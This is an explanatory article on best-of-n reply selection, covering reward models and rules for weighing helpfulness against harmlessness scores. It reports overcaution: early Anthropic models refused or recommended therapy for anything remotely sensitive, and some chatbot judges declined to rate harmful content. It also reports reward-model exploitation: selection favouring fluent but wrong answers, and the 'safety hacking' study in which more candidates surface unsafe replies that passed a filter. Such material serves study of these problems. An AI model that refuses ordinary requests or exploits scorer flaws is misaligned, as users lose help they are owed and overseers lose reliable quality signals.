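# Choosing one chatbot reply from several by helpfulness and harmlessness scores, and what the choice costs

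## How a chatbot picks one reply from several

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better answers from a chatbot without retraining it. The chatbot generates n replies to the same message, a second model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring reply. The second model, called the reward model, is trained on pairs of replies in which people marked the better one, so a higher score is a prediction that people would like the reply more. Older papers call the procedure rejection sampling or reranking.

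Selection is appealing because it needs only a chatbot, a scorer and spare computing power. But the scorer only approximates human judgement, and its scores are sometimes wrong. Because nobody sees the other replies, always showing the top-scoring one might also narrow the range of things the system tells people, even if it helps them more on average.

### Why the same message gets different replies

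A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, expresses the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. One different draw early in a reply changes the probabilities of everything after it, so two runs on the same message can diverge within a sentence.

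A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread. The model first gives each possible token i a raw number z_i, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

Here T is the temperature. If three tokens have raw numbers 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are 67%, 24% and 9%. Halving the temperature raises the first token's probability to 87% and lowers the last's to below 2%, while doubling it changes them to 51% and 19%. At T = 0 the model always picks the top token, so every run gives the same reply and there is nothing to select from. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI study of summaries of Reddit posts, therefore used a temperature of zero in its final comparisons, where each model wrote one summary, and 0.7 to generate batches to choose from.

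How much the replies differ depends on how they are generated. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) lists ten replies sampled from Google's chatbot Meena when it was asked why it liked the ocean. One told of a move to Hawaii and a degree in marine biology, another came from a speaker born in the desert, and a third was "It's pretty and soothing." The paper also tested beam search, which searches for the most probable text instead of drawing at random. Seven of its top ten replies were variants of "I don't like the ocean, I love it", and the other three asked why the user didn't like the ocean.

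### How comparisons become scores

A reward model is trained on a large number of human choices. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, collected these choices. Paid workers chatted with a model about anything they liked. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. In a separate task, the workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. This gave Anthropic separate data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

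To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model, remove the final layer that predicts tokens and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. That number is the preference score. The link between scores and choices comes from a 1952 statistical model by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his online course on training with human feedback, derives it in a few lines. Give each reply a positive strength, and let the chance that a judge picks reply A over reply B be A's share of their combined strength. Write each strength as e raised to the reply's score, divide top and bottom by A's strength, and the result is:

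P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, a gap of 2 predicts 88%, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and a score of 1.4 on its own has no meaning. Stiennon and colleagues fixed the zero point by convention, shifting the scores until the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

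Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the chosen reply scored 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scored 2 points lower, in which case the weights move much further.

The resulting probabilities can be quite accurate. Bai and colleagues sorted pairs of replies by score gap and checked how often workers had picked the higher-scoring reply. For reward models trained only on helpfulness data, the results followed the formula's curve very closely. Models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together were slightly underconfident, meaning people agreed with them a little more often than the scores implied.

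But the human choices are noisy. In the summarisation study, the researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons and with their hired labellers on 77%. Anthropic's researchers and workers agreed only about 63% of the time. A reward model also learns biases that its builders did not want. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries, then looked at the edits that also shortened them. Human judges preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time, which suggests a bias towards length.

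In Anthropic's worst case, a question about how American presidential elections work, the reward models scored a fluent, detailed but subtly wrong answer far higher than an admission of ignorance. Researchers had written both answers by hand, so the pair was unlike anything in the training data. The mistake still matters because best-of-n selection tends to choose replies that the reward model overrates.

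### The selection step

With the two models in place, the procedure is short:

1. Draw n replies to the user's message, independently of one another, from the base chatbot, which is the chatbot as it behaves with no selection. These replies form the candidate set.
2. Run the reward model on the message together with each candidate, and record the preference scores.
3. Show the candidate with the highest score and discard the others.

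If n = 4 and the replies score 0.3, −0.8, 1.6 and 0.6, the user sees the third, which has the highest score. The formula predicts that people would prefer it to the second-best reply 73% of the time and to the worst 92% of the time. Setting n to 1 is the same as using the base chatbot.

The choice depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling them all, or changing them in any other way that keeps the order, leaves the same reply on top. Stiennon and colleagues cited this as an advantage of the method when they used it to compare different scorers. Selection can only return one of the candidates, so if all four replies contain the same error, the user gets a reply with that error.

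Best-of-n needs no additional training but takes more computation for every reply, as Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) note in *WebGPT*, an OpenAI study of a model that searched the web and wrote answers with references. Sixteen candidates take about sixteen times the computation of generating one, plus sixteen runs of the reward model. The same computation could instead be used to run a larger model once, so the OpenAI team worked out which combinations of model size and n gave the best scores for a given amount of computation. A moderate amount of selection was usually best. The efficient combinations were 4 candidates for a model with 760 million parameters, 16 for one with 13 billion and 64 for one with 175 billion. Selection can also make users wait longer for a reply. Anthropic raised its workers' pay after they pointed out that conversations with the selecting system went more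 slowly.

### Reinforcement learning and selected training data

Developers can also use the same scores in reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself. The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. On its own, this process can drift towards odd text that exploits faults in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot's reply probabilities move away from where they started, usually measured by KL divergence. Liu and colleagues write the goal as the average score minus the KL divergence multiplied by a constant, which sets how close the chatbot stays to its starting point. Here the size of the scores matters as well as their order, because the penalty is subtracted from them.

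After this training, the chatbot writes one reply per message with the ordinary amount of computation. The extra computation is in the training, which took roughly 320 GPU-days for the larger summarisation model. A busy service might well prefer to do the extra computation once instead of with every message. A research team that wants to test a new reward model right away has good reason to choose selection, which doesn't need this training.

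In early comparisons, selection produced answers as good as or better than those from reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues found that human judges rated summaries from the two methods about equally good when their average reward scores were equal, although reinforcement learning had moved the model further from its starting point. In the web-search study, judges preferred the best of 64 answers to the unselected model's answer 68% of the time. They preferred the answer from the model trained by reinforcement learning 58% of the time, and combining the methods brought little improvement over selection alone. Nakano and colleagues suggested that web search suits selection unusually well because, with 64 attempts, the system can visit many more sites and judge the findings in hindsight. The ten-point difference may therefore not carry over to ordinary conversation. Selection can also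 be applied to a chatbot already trained by reinforcement learning.

Developers can also do all the selection before anyone uses the chatbot. They generate many replies to each prompt in a large set (Lambert suggests 10 to 30 or more per prompt), keep the top-scoring ones and train the chatbot to imitate them. The trained chatbot then generates one reply at a time, without a reward model. Lambert uses "rejection sampling" for this method and "best-of-N" for selection at answer time, but usage varies. WebGPT's developers called their answer-time selection rejection sampling, and Lambert's own lecture lists WebGPT among the examples of selecting training data. Readers of older papers therefore need the description of the procedure to tell which method the researchers used.

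### From Meena to Anthropic's assistants

Meena, announced in January 2020, chose its replies without a reward model. Its developers drew 20 candidates at a temperature of 0.88 and showed the one the model assigned the highest probability, a method they called sample-and-rank. Human judges marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, and the developers averaged the two percentages. Drawing 20 candidates instead of one raised that average by about 10 points. Replies chosen from 400 candidates made sense less often than those chosen from 20, an early hint that drawing more candidates can make replies worse. The developers tested only 1, 20 and 400 candidates, so the results don't show where the decline began.

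The full version of Meena also removed some candidates before ranking the rest. Adiwardana and colleagues wrote a rule that dropped replies repeating earlier turns, which raised the average from 74% to 79%, and used a classifier to remove potentially toxic candidates.

Ranking by probability often picks bland text. OpenAI's summarisation project, published in September of the same year, ranked summaries with reward models trained on human preferences. The researchers drew up to 2,048 summaries of a post and compared selection by these models with selection by ROUGE, an older automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. With ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller number of summaries and at a much lower level. They also had labellers compare selected summaries, so later reward models were trained partly on the output of earlier selection.

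WebGPT followed in December 2021 and made selection central to the finished system, which chose the highest-scoring of 64 answers. In 56% of comparisons, judges preferred its answers to those written by the people who had demonstrated the task.

In its 2022 project, Anthropic used reply selection to collect data. It trained its first reward models on 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. It then used an early reward model to choose among replies, usually 16, from a model with 52 billion parameters, and showed workers the chosen replies during live chats. Those chats produced another 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons, which Anthropic added to the training data for the next reward models. In the last phase, workers mostly chatted with models trained by reinforcement learning.

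### Use in 2025 and 2026

Best-of-n remains a standard tool in research. Lambert describes it as a common baseline for reinforcement learning, and Liu and colleagues list algorithms that work at answer time among the field's recent extensions. *Best of N sampling*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's open-source training library, describes a ready-made sampler that draws four candidates by default and returns the top-scoring one. Hugging Face deprecated the sampler in version 0.24 of the library and scheduled its removal for version 0.25. This is weak evidence of falling interest, since a programmer can write the procedure in a few lines.

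It is harder to tell whether commercial products choose among several replies. OpenAI came closest to acknowledging it in 2025, when it described the Pro setting of GPT-5 as its ordinary GPT-5 reasoning model run with parallel computation at answer time. That could mean scoring several answers and showing the best, taking a majority vote, or merging the answers into a new one. It is unclear from the description which method OpenAI meant.

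The most obvious sources don't disclose whether ordinary consumer chatbots choose one reply from several. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason at length before it answers, but doesn't mention drawing several replies and choosing one. The corresponding section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is nearly the same on this point. The GPT-5.6 card does describe classifiers that monitor two of the models, Sol and Terra, and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it, but these classifiers don't choose among several replies.

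Outsiders can't work out the number of candidates from the amount of computing used, either. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on an OpenAI paper whose benchmark table named three Pro versions of GPT-5.6. The paper gave an average of about 33,200 tokens for the standard Sol model at its highest setting; sixteen independent runs of that length would use more than half a million. It gave no figure for the Pro runs. OpenAI's researchers said that no comparable token count was available, but The Decoder thought it more likely that the company did not want to share one.

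## How helpfulness and harmlessness scores are combined into one choice

Best-of-n selection needs a single ranking of the candidates, but people want at least two things from a chatbot. It should be helpful, which means doing what they ask and doing it well, and harmless, which means not abusing anyone or helping someone hurt other people. These goals don't conflict for most messages. Almost any decent reply to a question about soup, for example, is harmless. They conflict when a request is dangerous, because the most complete answer is often the most harmful. A developer who scores both qualities has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for a given gain in harmlessness, and the formula that combines the scores applies that decision to every message.

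### What the workers' choices left out

Anthropic's workers chose the more helpful reply in one task and the more harmful reply in the other. Bai and colleagues asked for the more harmful reply so that workers could trick the model as thoroughly as possible. Each conversation continued from the chosen reply, so conversations about ordinary tasks tended to improve as they went on, while those in which workers provoked the model got worse.

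If both replies to someone planning a bank robbery are bad, the worker's choice shows only which one is worse. A reward model can learn from such choices what to avoid, but not what a good answer to a harmful request looks like.

The gap caused problems when Anthropic trained chatbots on the scores. "I can't answer that" earns a high harmlessness score and is easy to learn. Early in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. They would have preferred a "hostage negotiator", their nickname for a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it.

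Their partial fix was to train on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. For future projects, they recommended having workers choose the better reply in both tasks. That needs careful instructions, because in early trials some workers got confused when they had to provoke harmful replies and also pick the least harmful one.

To measure the conflict, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures of the two datasets. Every mixture had 42,000 comparisons, and the helpfulness share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. A reward model trained on only one dataset did much worse on the other than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing between two replies. Its errors were systematic, because it had learned a pattern that predicts the wrong reply on the other dataset. A helpfulness-only model favours the reply that does more of what the user asked, but when the request is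 harmful, workers usually marked that reply as worse.

Choosing replies with a helpfulness-only scorer is therefore dangerous. If a chatbot generates 16 replies to a harmful request and this scorer picks one, the user will tend to get one of the more harmful replies.

### One reward model trained on both kinds of data

The simplest remedy is to train one reward model on both datasets and select by its single score. The developer minimises a total training penalty:

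L = L_helpfulness + λ · L_harmlessness

Each L is the average penalty for wrong predictions on one dataset, and λ (lambda) sets how much the harmlessness errors count. λ affects only the training, since this model produces a single score and leaves no separate scores to weight when choosing a reply.

Anthropic tried values of λ from 1 to 10. Raising λ from 1 to 10 cut helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% for the smallest model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for the largest, with 52 billion. Larger models were also less sensitive to the proportions of the data mixture. Bai and colleagues suggest that a mixed reward model may in effect identify the kind of request and then score the reply accordingly, which larger models do better.

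The method takes little compute because one scorer gives each candidate a single number. But the developer fixes the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness during training, so a company that wants a stricter chatbot for schools has to train another reward model. A developer also can't tell from a low score alone whether the reply was dangerous or merely useless.

### A weighted sum of two scores

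Developers who keep the helpfulness and harmlessness scores separate can change the balance between them at any time. Suppose a user asks how many painkillers it is safe to take at once, and the chatbot generates four replies. One reward model scores the replies for helpfulness and another scores them for harmlessness. The last two columns show the sum of the two scores under different weights.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum, equal weights | Sum, harmlessness × 4 |
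|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full answer | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| B: answer with a warning | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| C: vague referral | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| D: refusal | −1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |

Selecting on helpfulness alone gives A. The weighted sum is

score = h + w · s

where h is the helpfulness score, s the harmlessness score and w the weight on harmlessness. Equal weights (w = 1) give B, and a weight of 4 gives D. The weight works as an exchange rate: at w = 4, the developer will give up as much as four points of helpfulness for one point of harmlessness. In this example A wins for weights below 0.25, B up to about 2.17, C up to 3, and D for anything higher. The range for C is narrow, and a small change can close it. If C's harmlessness score were 1.5 instead of 1.6, no weight at all would select it, because either B or D would always have a higher sum.

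C wins under a different rule, in which the developer rejects any reply with a harmlessness score below 1.5 and then picks the most helpful one left. This rule eliminates A and B, and C is more helpful than D. The same four replies and scores have now produced four different winners, so the combining rule can matter as much as the quality of the reward models.

### Why the scores need a common scale

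Adding two scores makes sense only if a point means roughly the same in both, which isn't guaranteed when the reward models are trained separately. One model may output probabilities between 0 and 1 while the other outputs numbers between −10 and 10. Even two models of the same design can differ in scale, because clearer training data usually lead to wider gaps between scores.

Suppose the harmlessness model in the example had ranked the replies the same way but given scores ten times as large: −10, 10, 16 and 20. With equal weights, the sums would then be −8.0, 11.5, 16.2 and 19.0, and the user would get the refusal. The developer's weight of 1 would have the same effect as a weight of 10 on the original harmlessness scores.

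The usual correction is to subtract each scoring model's average score and divide by its standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), DeepMind's paper on a chatbot named Sparrow, describes doing this with running averages during reinforcement learning, because the two kinds of scorer had different output ranges. Only the division affects the choice in a weighted sum, since subtracting an average changes every candidate's total by the same amount. The subtraction also matters when there is a threshold, because it moves the scores relative to a fixed cut-off.

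It also matters which replies go into the average. If a developer standardised the scores within each candidate set, four equally harmless soup recipes would end up with large differences in their harmlessness scores, because dividing by a tiny spread magnifies noise. Averaging over replies to many different messages avoids this. Either way, the developer still has to choose how much weight to give a typical difference in harm.

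### A safety threshold, then ranking

A threshold rule removes candidates that look unsafe and ranks the rest on quality. Google's chatbot LaMDA, a successor to Meena, worked this way. According to *LaMDA* (2022), the system discarded every candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold and ranked the others by

3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the predicted probability that people would describe the reply in that way. Google's developers gave sensibleness triple weight because it worked well across their measures. A dull reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 scores 3.2 and narrowly beats a more specific but less sensible one with 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2, which scores 3.1.

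Google avoided part of the scale problem in LaMDA by having workers judge each reply on its own instead of comparing two. A reply counted as safe if, for every safety objective, at least two of three workers said it did not violate that objective. A threshold on the resulting prediction is therefore a minimum probability that the reply is safe. Scoring also took little extra compute, because the model that wrote the reply graded it using only a few more tokens.

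Thresholds have an appealing property: no amount of helpfulness can buy back a reply that fails. But the filter makes mistakes, and ranking can then favour them. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analysed this problem mathematically. In the simplest bad case, a small fraction ε of all replies are unsafe, pass the filter anyway and score higher than every safe reply. The system then shows an unsafe reply whenever the candidate set contains at least one of them, which happens with probability

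1 − (1 − ε)^n

With ε at 1%, this probability is 1% for a single reply, 15% for 16 candidates, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. The filter is equally accurate in every case, but with more candidates, one of the rare replies it misjudges is more likely to be chosen.

Real scorers are less extreme, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They took 714 harmful prompts from three public collections and drew 256 replies to each from a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, filtered the replies, and Beaver, a reward model, ranked those that passed. A separate classifier then judged whether the selected reply was harmful. The share of selected replies judged harmful rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. When another reward model, Skywork, ranked the same replies after the same filter, the share instead fell to 6.8%.

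The difference came from how the two reward models ranked the replies that passed the filter. With 256 candidates, there were 1.6% of cases in which every reply that passed was harmful, whichever model did the ranking. In a further 11.7% of cases, Beaver ranked a harmful reply above all the safe ones, against 5.3% for Skywork. Beaver comes from a project that trains its reward model on helpfulness judgements alone, so Anthropic's worse-than-chance result offers a plausible explanation, though Wachi and colleagues did not test it. All the prompts were attempts to get harmful content, and the final judge was an imperfect model, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. The comparison between the reward models is more informative because nothing else changed, and it shows that safety depends on the ranking as well as the filter.

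The researchers also tested drawing at random from the replies that pass the filter, giving higher-scoring replies better odds, up to a limit. This caps how much extra candidates can amplify the filter's mistakes, but it isn't always safer in practice. With Skywork and 256 candidates, it produced harmful replies 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the highest-scoring reply that passed.

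A threshold rule also needs a fallback for when no reply passes. In the painkiller example, a threshold above 2.0 would remove all four replies. The system would then have to generate more replies, show a stock refusal or show no reply.

### Switching between scores

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, describes a rule that uses one score or the other. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because its developers expected a single model to struggle with both. Their combined score was

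- the safety score, if the prompt carried a tag marking it as likely to draw out unsafe replies, or if the reply's safety score was below 0.15;
- the helpfulness score in all other cases.

Meta used this rule to train the chatbot with reinforcement learning, rescaling the result before subtracting the KL penalty. The rule could also be used to choose among replies for a live user, though Meta did not present it that way. Both scores run from 0 to 1. Converting the painkiller scores to that range with the formula for preference probabilities changes reply A's harmlessness from −1.0 to 0.27, which is above the cut-off. A would therefore win on helpfulness if the prompt had no tag, but if it had one, only safety would count and the user would get the refusal. The rule would not choose B, the answer with a warning, in either case, although many people would probably consider it the best of the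 four.

On Meta's safety test, 89% of the replies below the cut-off were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55% of the unsafe replies, so the method relied heavily on the prompt tags to apply the safety score to the rest. Switching scores also makes the combined score jump at the cut-off. On an untagged prompt, a reply with a safety score of 0.14 keeps that as its combined score. A slightly safer reply, at 0.16, gets its helpfulness score instead, and if that is 0.05, it ranks lower. Such cases may average out over many replies in training, but when the scores are used to choose one reply, a single case could decide what the user sees.

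### Preference and rule-breaking together

Sparrow's developers replaced the general idea of harm with a list of specific rules, such as not giving medical advice and not using stereotypes. One reward model predicted which reply people would prefer. Another estimated, for each rule, the probability that the chatbot had followed it. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* gives the formula for choosing a reply, which one can write as

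score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(h − h̄))) × (r₁ · r₂ · … · r_k)^(1/k)

Here h is the reply's preference score, h̄ is the average preference score on a set of test replies, and r₁ to r_k are the probabilities that the reply followed each of the k rules. The first factor uses the Bradley–Terry formula again to give the probability that people would prefer this reply to an average one. The second is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities. Because both factors are on a probability scale, they need no separate rescaling.

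Sparrow sampled eight candidates, four without a web search and four based on search results, so the same choice also determined whether to show the user evidence. Multiplying the factors favours replies that do reasonably well on both. With an average preference score of zero and a single rule whose probability comes from the harmlessness score, the formula gives painkiller reply B the highest score, 0.60, followed by C with 0.46 and A and D with 0.24 each.

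With many rules, however, averaging reduces the effect of a single violation. Sparrow's developers used 18 rules in their tests with attackers. A reply with a 99% chance of following 17 of them and a 1% chance of following the last has a geometric mean of 0.77. If people would prefer that reply to an average one 80% of the time, its total is 0.61. A reply that is 99% likely to follow each rule but has a preference probability of 60% has a lower total, 0.59. A well-liked reply can therefore be chosen despite almost certainly breaking a rule, which a threshold on each rule would prevent.

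### Safety as a limit at reply time

In all the rules so far, somebody picks a weight or cut-off largely by trial and error. Methods from 2025 and 2026 instead start with a limit on harm and derive the selection rule from it. They usually measure harm with a cost model, which works like a reward model but gives higher scores to more harmful replies.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, select the candidate with the highest value of

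h − λ · c

where c is the cost. This is the weighted sum again, with cost in place of harmlessness. The new part is the way they find λ, which here does act on the scores at selection time:

1. Collect a small set of typical prompts and draw several replies to each from the base chatbot.
2. Score every reply for helpfulness and cost.
3. For a trial value of λ, estimate the average cost that would result if the system favoured replies with a high combined score.
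4. Raise λ if the average is over the limit and lower it if there is room to spare, until the two match.

The search is quick because the average cost never rises as λ increases. It finds the smallest penalty that meets the limit, so the chatbot gives up no more helpfulness than it has to. The mathematics assumes that the system picks replies at random, with probabilities that grow with the score. Best-of-n always takes the top-scoring reply, so the mathematics describes it only approximately. In tests on two models with 3 billion parameters, the approximation was close enough that smaller values of λ broke the limit, while larger ones met it but gave up more helpfulness than necessary.

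For the Llama model, the procedure gave λ = 0.6. On 1,024 test prompts, scored with other reward and cost models, selection without a penalty produced highly harmful replies, while a penalty of 2.0 lost helpfulness for little extra safety. When Chittepu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the replies from 1 to 10, its ratings barely changed with λ. A chatbot trained with both scores, using a method called Safe RLHF, did better overall than selection under both evaluations.

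A limit on the average cost allows individual replies to far exceed it. If nine replies have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. The guarantee also depends on the calibration prompts. A λ that Chittepu's team tuned on one group of users may be too low for another group that asks more dangerous questions.

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) instead sets a budget for each reply, so good replies can't offset a bad one. The method tracks cost and steers the text as the chatbot writes it, so it does more than choose among finished replies. The tests counted a reply as safe if its total cost was 10 or less. The budget is only as reliable as the cost model, which can miss harm just as a filter can.

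A third option is to penalise only the harm above a limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) builds its method around a penalty of this kind and applies it to best-of-n as well as to training. For a single reply, such a penalty has the form

h − k · max(0, c − d)

where d is the limit and k the size of the penalty. Suppose the cost of each painkiller reply is its harmlessness score with the sign reversed, the limit is zero and k is 4. Only A exceeds the limit, its total falls to −2.0, and B wins with 1.5. The ordinary weighted sum with a weight of 4 picked the refusal, because it kept rewarding extra harmlessness that nobody needed. Here a refusal earns nothing for being safer than the limit requires.

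With ten candidates, over 90% of the method's replies were safe, compared with 60% for a chatbot trained with Safe RLHF. The candidates came from a chatbot that had already gone through safety training, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from selection.

### Can one reward model judge both well?

All these rules matter less if a good reward model judges both helpfulness and harmlessness well. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested this with a benchmark of more than 18,000 pairs of replies to real users' prompts, covering 37 kinds of helpfulness task and 12 kinds of harm. GPT-4 supplied the labels, which agreed with human judges in 75% of helpfulness cases and 78% of harmlessness cases. In one part of the benchmark, which imitates best-of-n, a reward model passes an item only if it ranks the winning reply above every losing one.

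Among the ten best models, the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings had a correlation of −0.57, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge of helpfulness in the best-of-n part, with 71% correct, but got 52% on harmlessness. Starling-RM-34B, a dedicated reward model, got 60% on helpfulness and 67% on harmlessness.

The result is weaker evidence of a trade-off than it appears. Across the 18 models with both best-of-n scores in the published table, the correlation between the two scores is about +0.77, so models that judge helpfulness well usually judge harmlessness well too. Restricting the comparison to the top ten can create a negative correlation, because a model with a mediocre score on one measure gets into the top ten only if it scores very well on the other. Zhou and colleagues also found that general chatbots acting as judges sometimes declined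 to take sides on harmful content because of their own safety rules, which lowers their harmlessness score even if they can tell the replies apart. Overall, better models seem to improve on both measures, though the leaders still have different strengths.

A newer benchmark supports this. Instead of comparing reward models' scores, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, froze each model and trained a small classifier to predict, from the model's internal representation of a reply, how people had rated that reply on six qualities, including helpfulness and harmlessness. No model ranked high on all six, but GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B beat the baseline of the same size on both harmlessness (91% against 80%) and helpfulness (71% against 66%). UltraRM-13B beat its baseline by 13 points on helpfulness but fell 24 points behind on harmlessness. How a developer trains the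 reward model evidently makes a large difference. The harmlessness and helpfulness ratings came from different collections of replies, so the test couldn't measure what happens when the two criteria conflict over one reply.

The measured size of the trade-off also depends on which model rates the replies. Across all their methods and penalty settings, Chittepu's team found a correlation of 0.73 between GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, compared with 0.13 for the specialised reward and cost models. They concluded that GPT-4o-mini tends to merge the two qualities into one overall rating, which would explain why its ratings hardly changed when the penalty did. A study that relies on such a judge could miss a real trade-off.

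### How much of the conflict comes from the labels

Anthropic's datasets made helpfulness and harmlessness seem to conflict more than they need to. If workers only mark the more harmful reply, a bare refusal almost never loses, although an explanation or a safer alternative might help the user more. Labels that separate good refusals from poor ones would reduce this conflict. Zhou's benchmark has such labels, which can rank one harmless reply above another, for example when a user mentions self-harm and needs care as well as caution. But finer distinctions are harder to agree on. GPT-4 and human judges agreed on 78% of these comparisons, against 89% in an older benchmark that mostly tested whether the chatbot had refused.

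Specific rules seem to reduce the disagreement. Sparrow's developers had pairs of people judge the same conversations. Their agreement was 0.53 on whether a reply had broken any of the specific rules and 0.37 on whether it was harmful in general, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained rule by rule was also better at spotting violations than one trained on a single idea of harm.

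Mixing helpfulness and safety comparisons in the training data also helps. Meta's helpfulness reward model, which saw some safety comparisons during training, chose correctly in 62.8% of cases on Meta's safety test. That is slightly below the safety model's 64.5% and far above the worse-than-chance results of Anthropic's single-purpose models. The safety model, which got only a tenth of its data from helpfulness comparisons, scored 56.2% on helpfulness, against the helpfulness model's 63.2%. *Llama 2* attributes the remaining difference to a tension between the two tasks, because a model that judges both must pick the better reply and also recognise when the prompt is an attack.

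Larger models are better at recognising harmful requests. Anthropic's researchers tried to detect these requests by measuring how far a model's internal activity on each one lay from its activity on a large set of ordinary requests. With no harmful examples to learn from, the largest model's distance was higher for a harmful request than for an ordinary one about 85% of the time. With ten harmful examples, this rose to 94%, compared with 86% for the smallest model. Bai and colleagues think this ability may be why weighting harmlessness more heavily hurt the 52-billion-parameter reward model's performance so little. A scorer that can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones is less likely to reward caution everywhere, but people still have to decide which replies it should prefer when a request is dangerous.

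## What probability theory predicts about the gain and the change in replies

Any rule for combining helpfulness and harmlessness scores produces a single ranking of the candidates, and the user sees the top one. The number of candidates, n, is therefore enough to calculate how often the selected reply outscores one drawn without selection and how much more likely selection can make any given reply. Whether people prefer the selected reply depends on the scorer's mistakes, and theorists disagree about how good the method is when the scorer makes them.

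### From scores to ranks

Replacing each reply's score with its rank simplifies the calculation. A reply's rank is the share of the base chatbot's replies to the same message that score lower, so a reply at rank 0.9 outscores 90% of them. If no two replies tie, a random reply's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 for any chatbot, message and scorer, because 10% of replies rank below 0.1, half rank below 0.5, and so on.

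Best-of-n draws n of these ranks and keeps the largest. The largest is below some value t only if all n are, and the draws are independent, so

P(selected rank ≤ t) = t^n

With 16 candidates, the selected reply comes from the top 10% in 81% of cases and from the top 4% in half of cases.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use the same idea to find the probability of each particular reply. Line up all the possible replies from lowest score to highest, and give each one a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its probability. Selection returns reply y whenever the largest of the n ranks falls within y's stretch, so

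P(selected reply is y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

where F(y) is the probability that a reply from the base chatbot scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores lower. Take a reply that the base chatbot gives 2% of the time. If it sits just above the middle, from 0.50 to 0.52, then choosing from four candidates cuts its probability to 1.1%. If it sits at the very top, its probability rises to 7.8%.

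### The win rate by the scorer's own scores

How often does the selected reply outscore a fresh reply from the base chatbot? Draw n + 1 replies, give n of them to the selecting system and keep the last one as its opponent. Each of the n + 1 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(n + 1). The selecting system's win rate is therefore

n / (n + 1)

which is 80% for 4 candidates, 94% for 16 and 98% for 64. Ties count as half a win and can only lower the figure, so Beirami and colleagues state it as an upper limit.

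A high win rate by the scorer's own numbers is no evidence of quality, because a scorer that assigned numbers at random would also reach 94% with 16 candidates. The win rate also counts any lead, however small, as a full win. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, they would prefer the best of 16 to an unselected reply only about 80% of the time, even with a flawless scorer. In the web-search study, human judges preferred the highest-scoring of 64 answers 68% of the time, compared with a 98% win rate by the scorer's own numbers.

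### How far selection moves the chatbot

KL divergence measures how much the selecting system's replies differ from the base chatbot's. It is the average, over the selecting system's replies, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each reply's probability under the selecting system to its probability under the base chatbot. It is zero only when both systems give every reply with the same probability.

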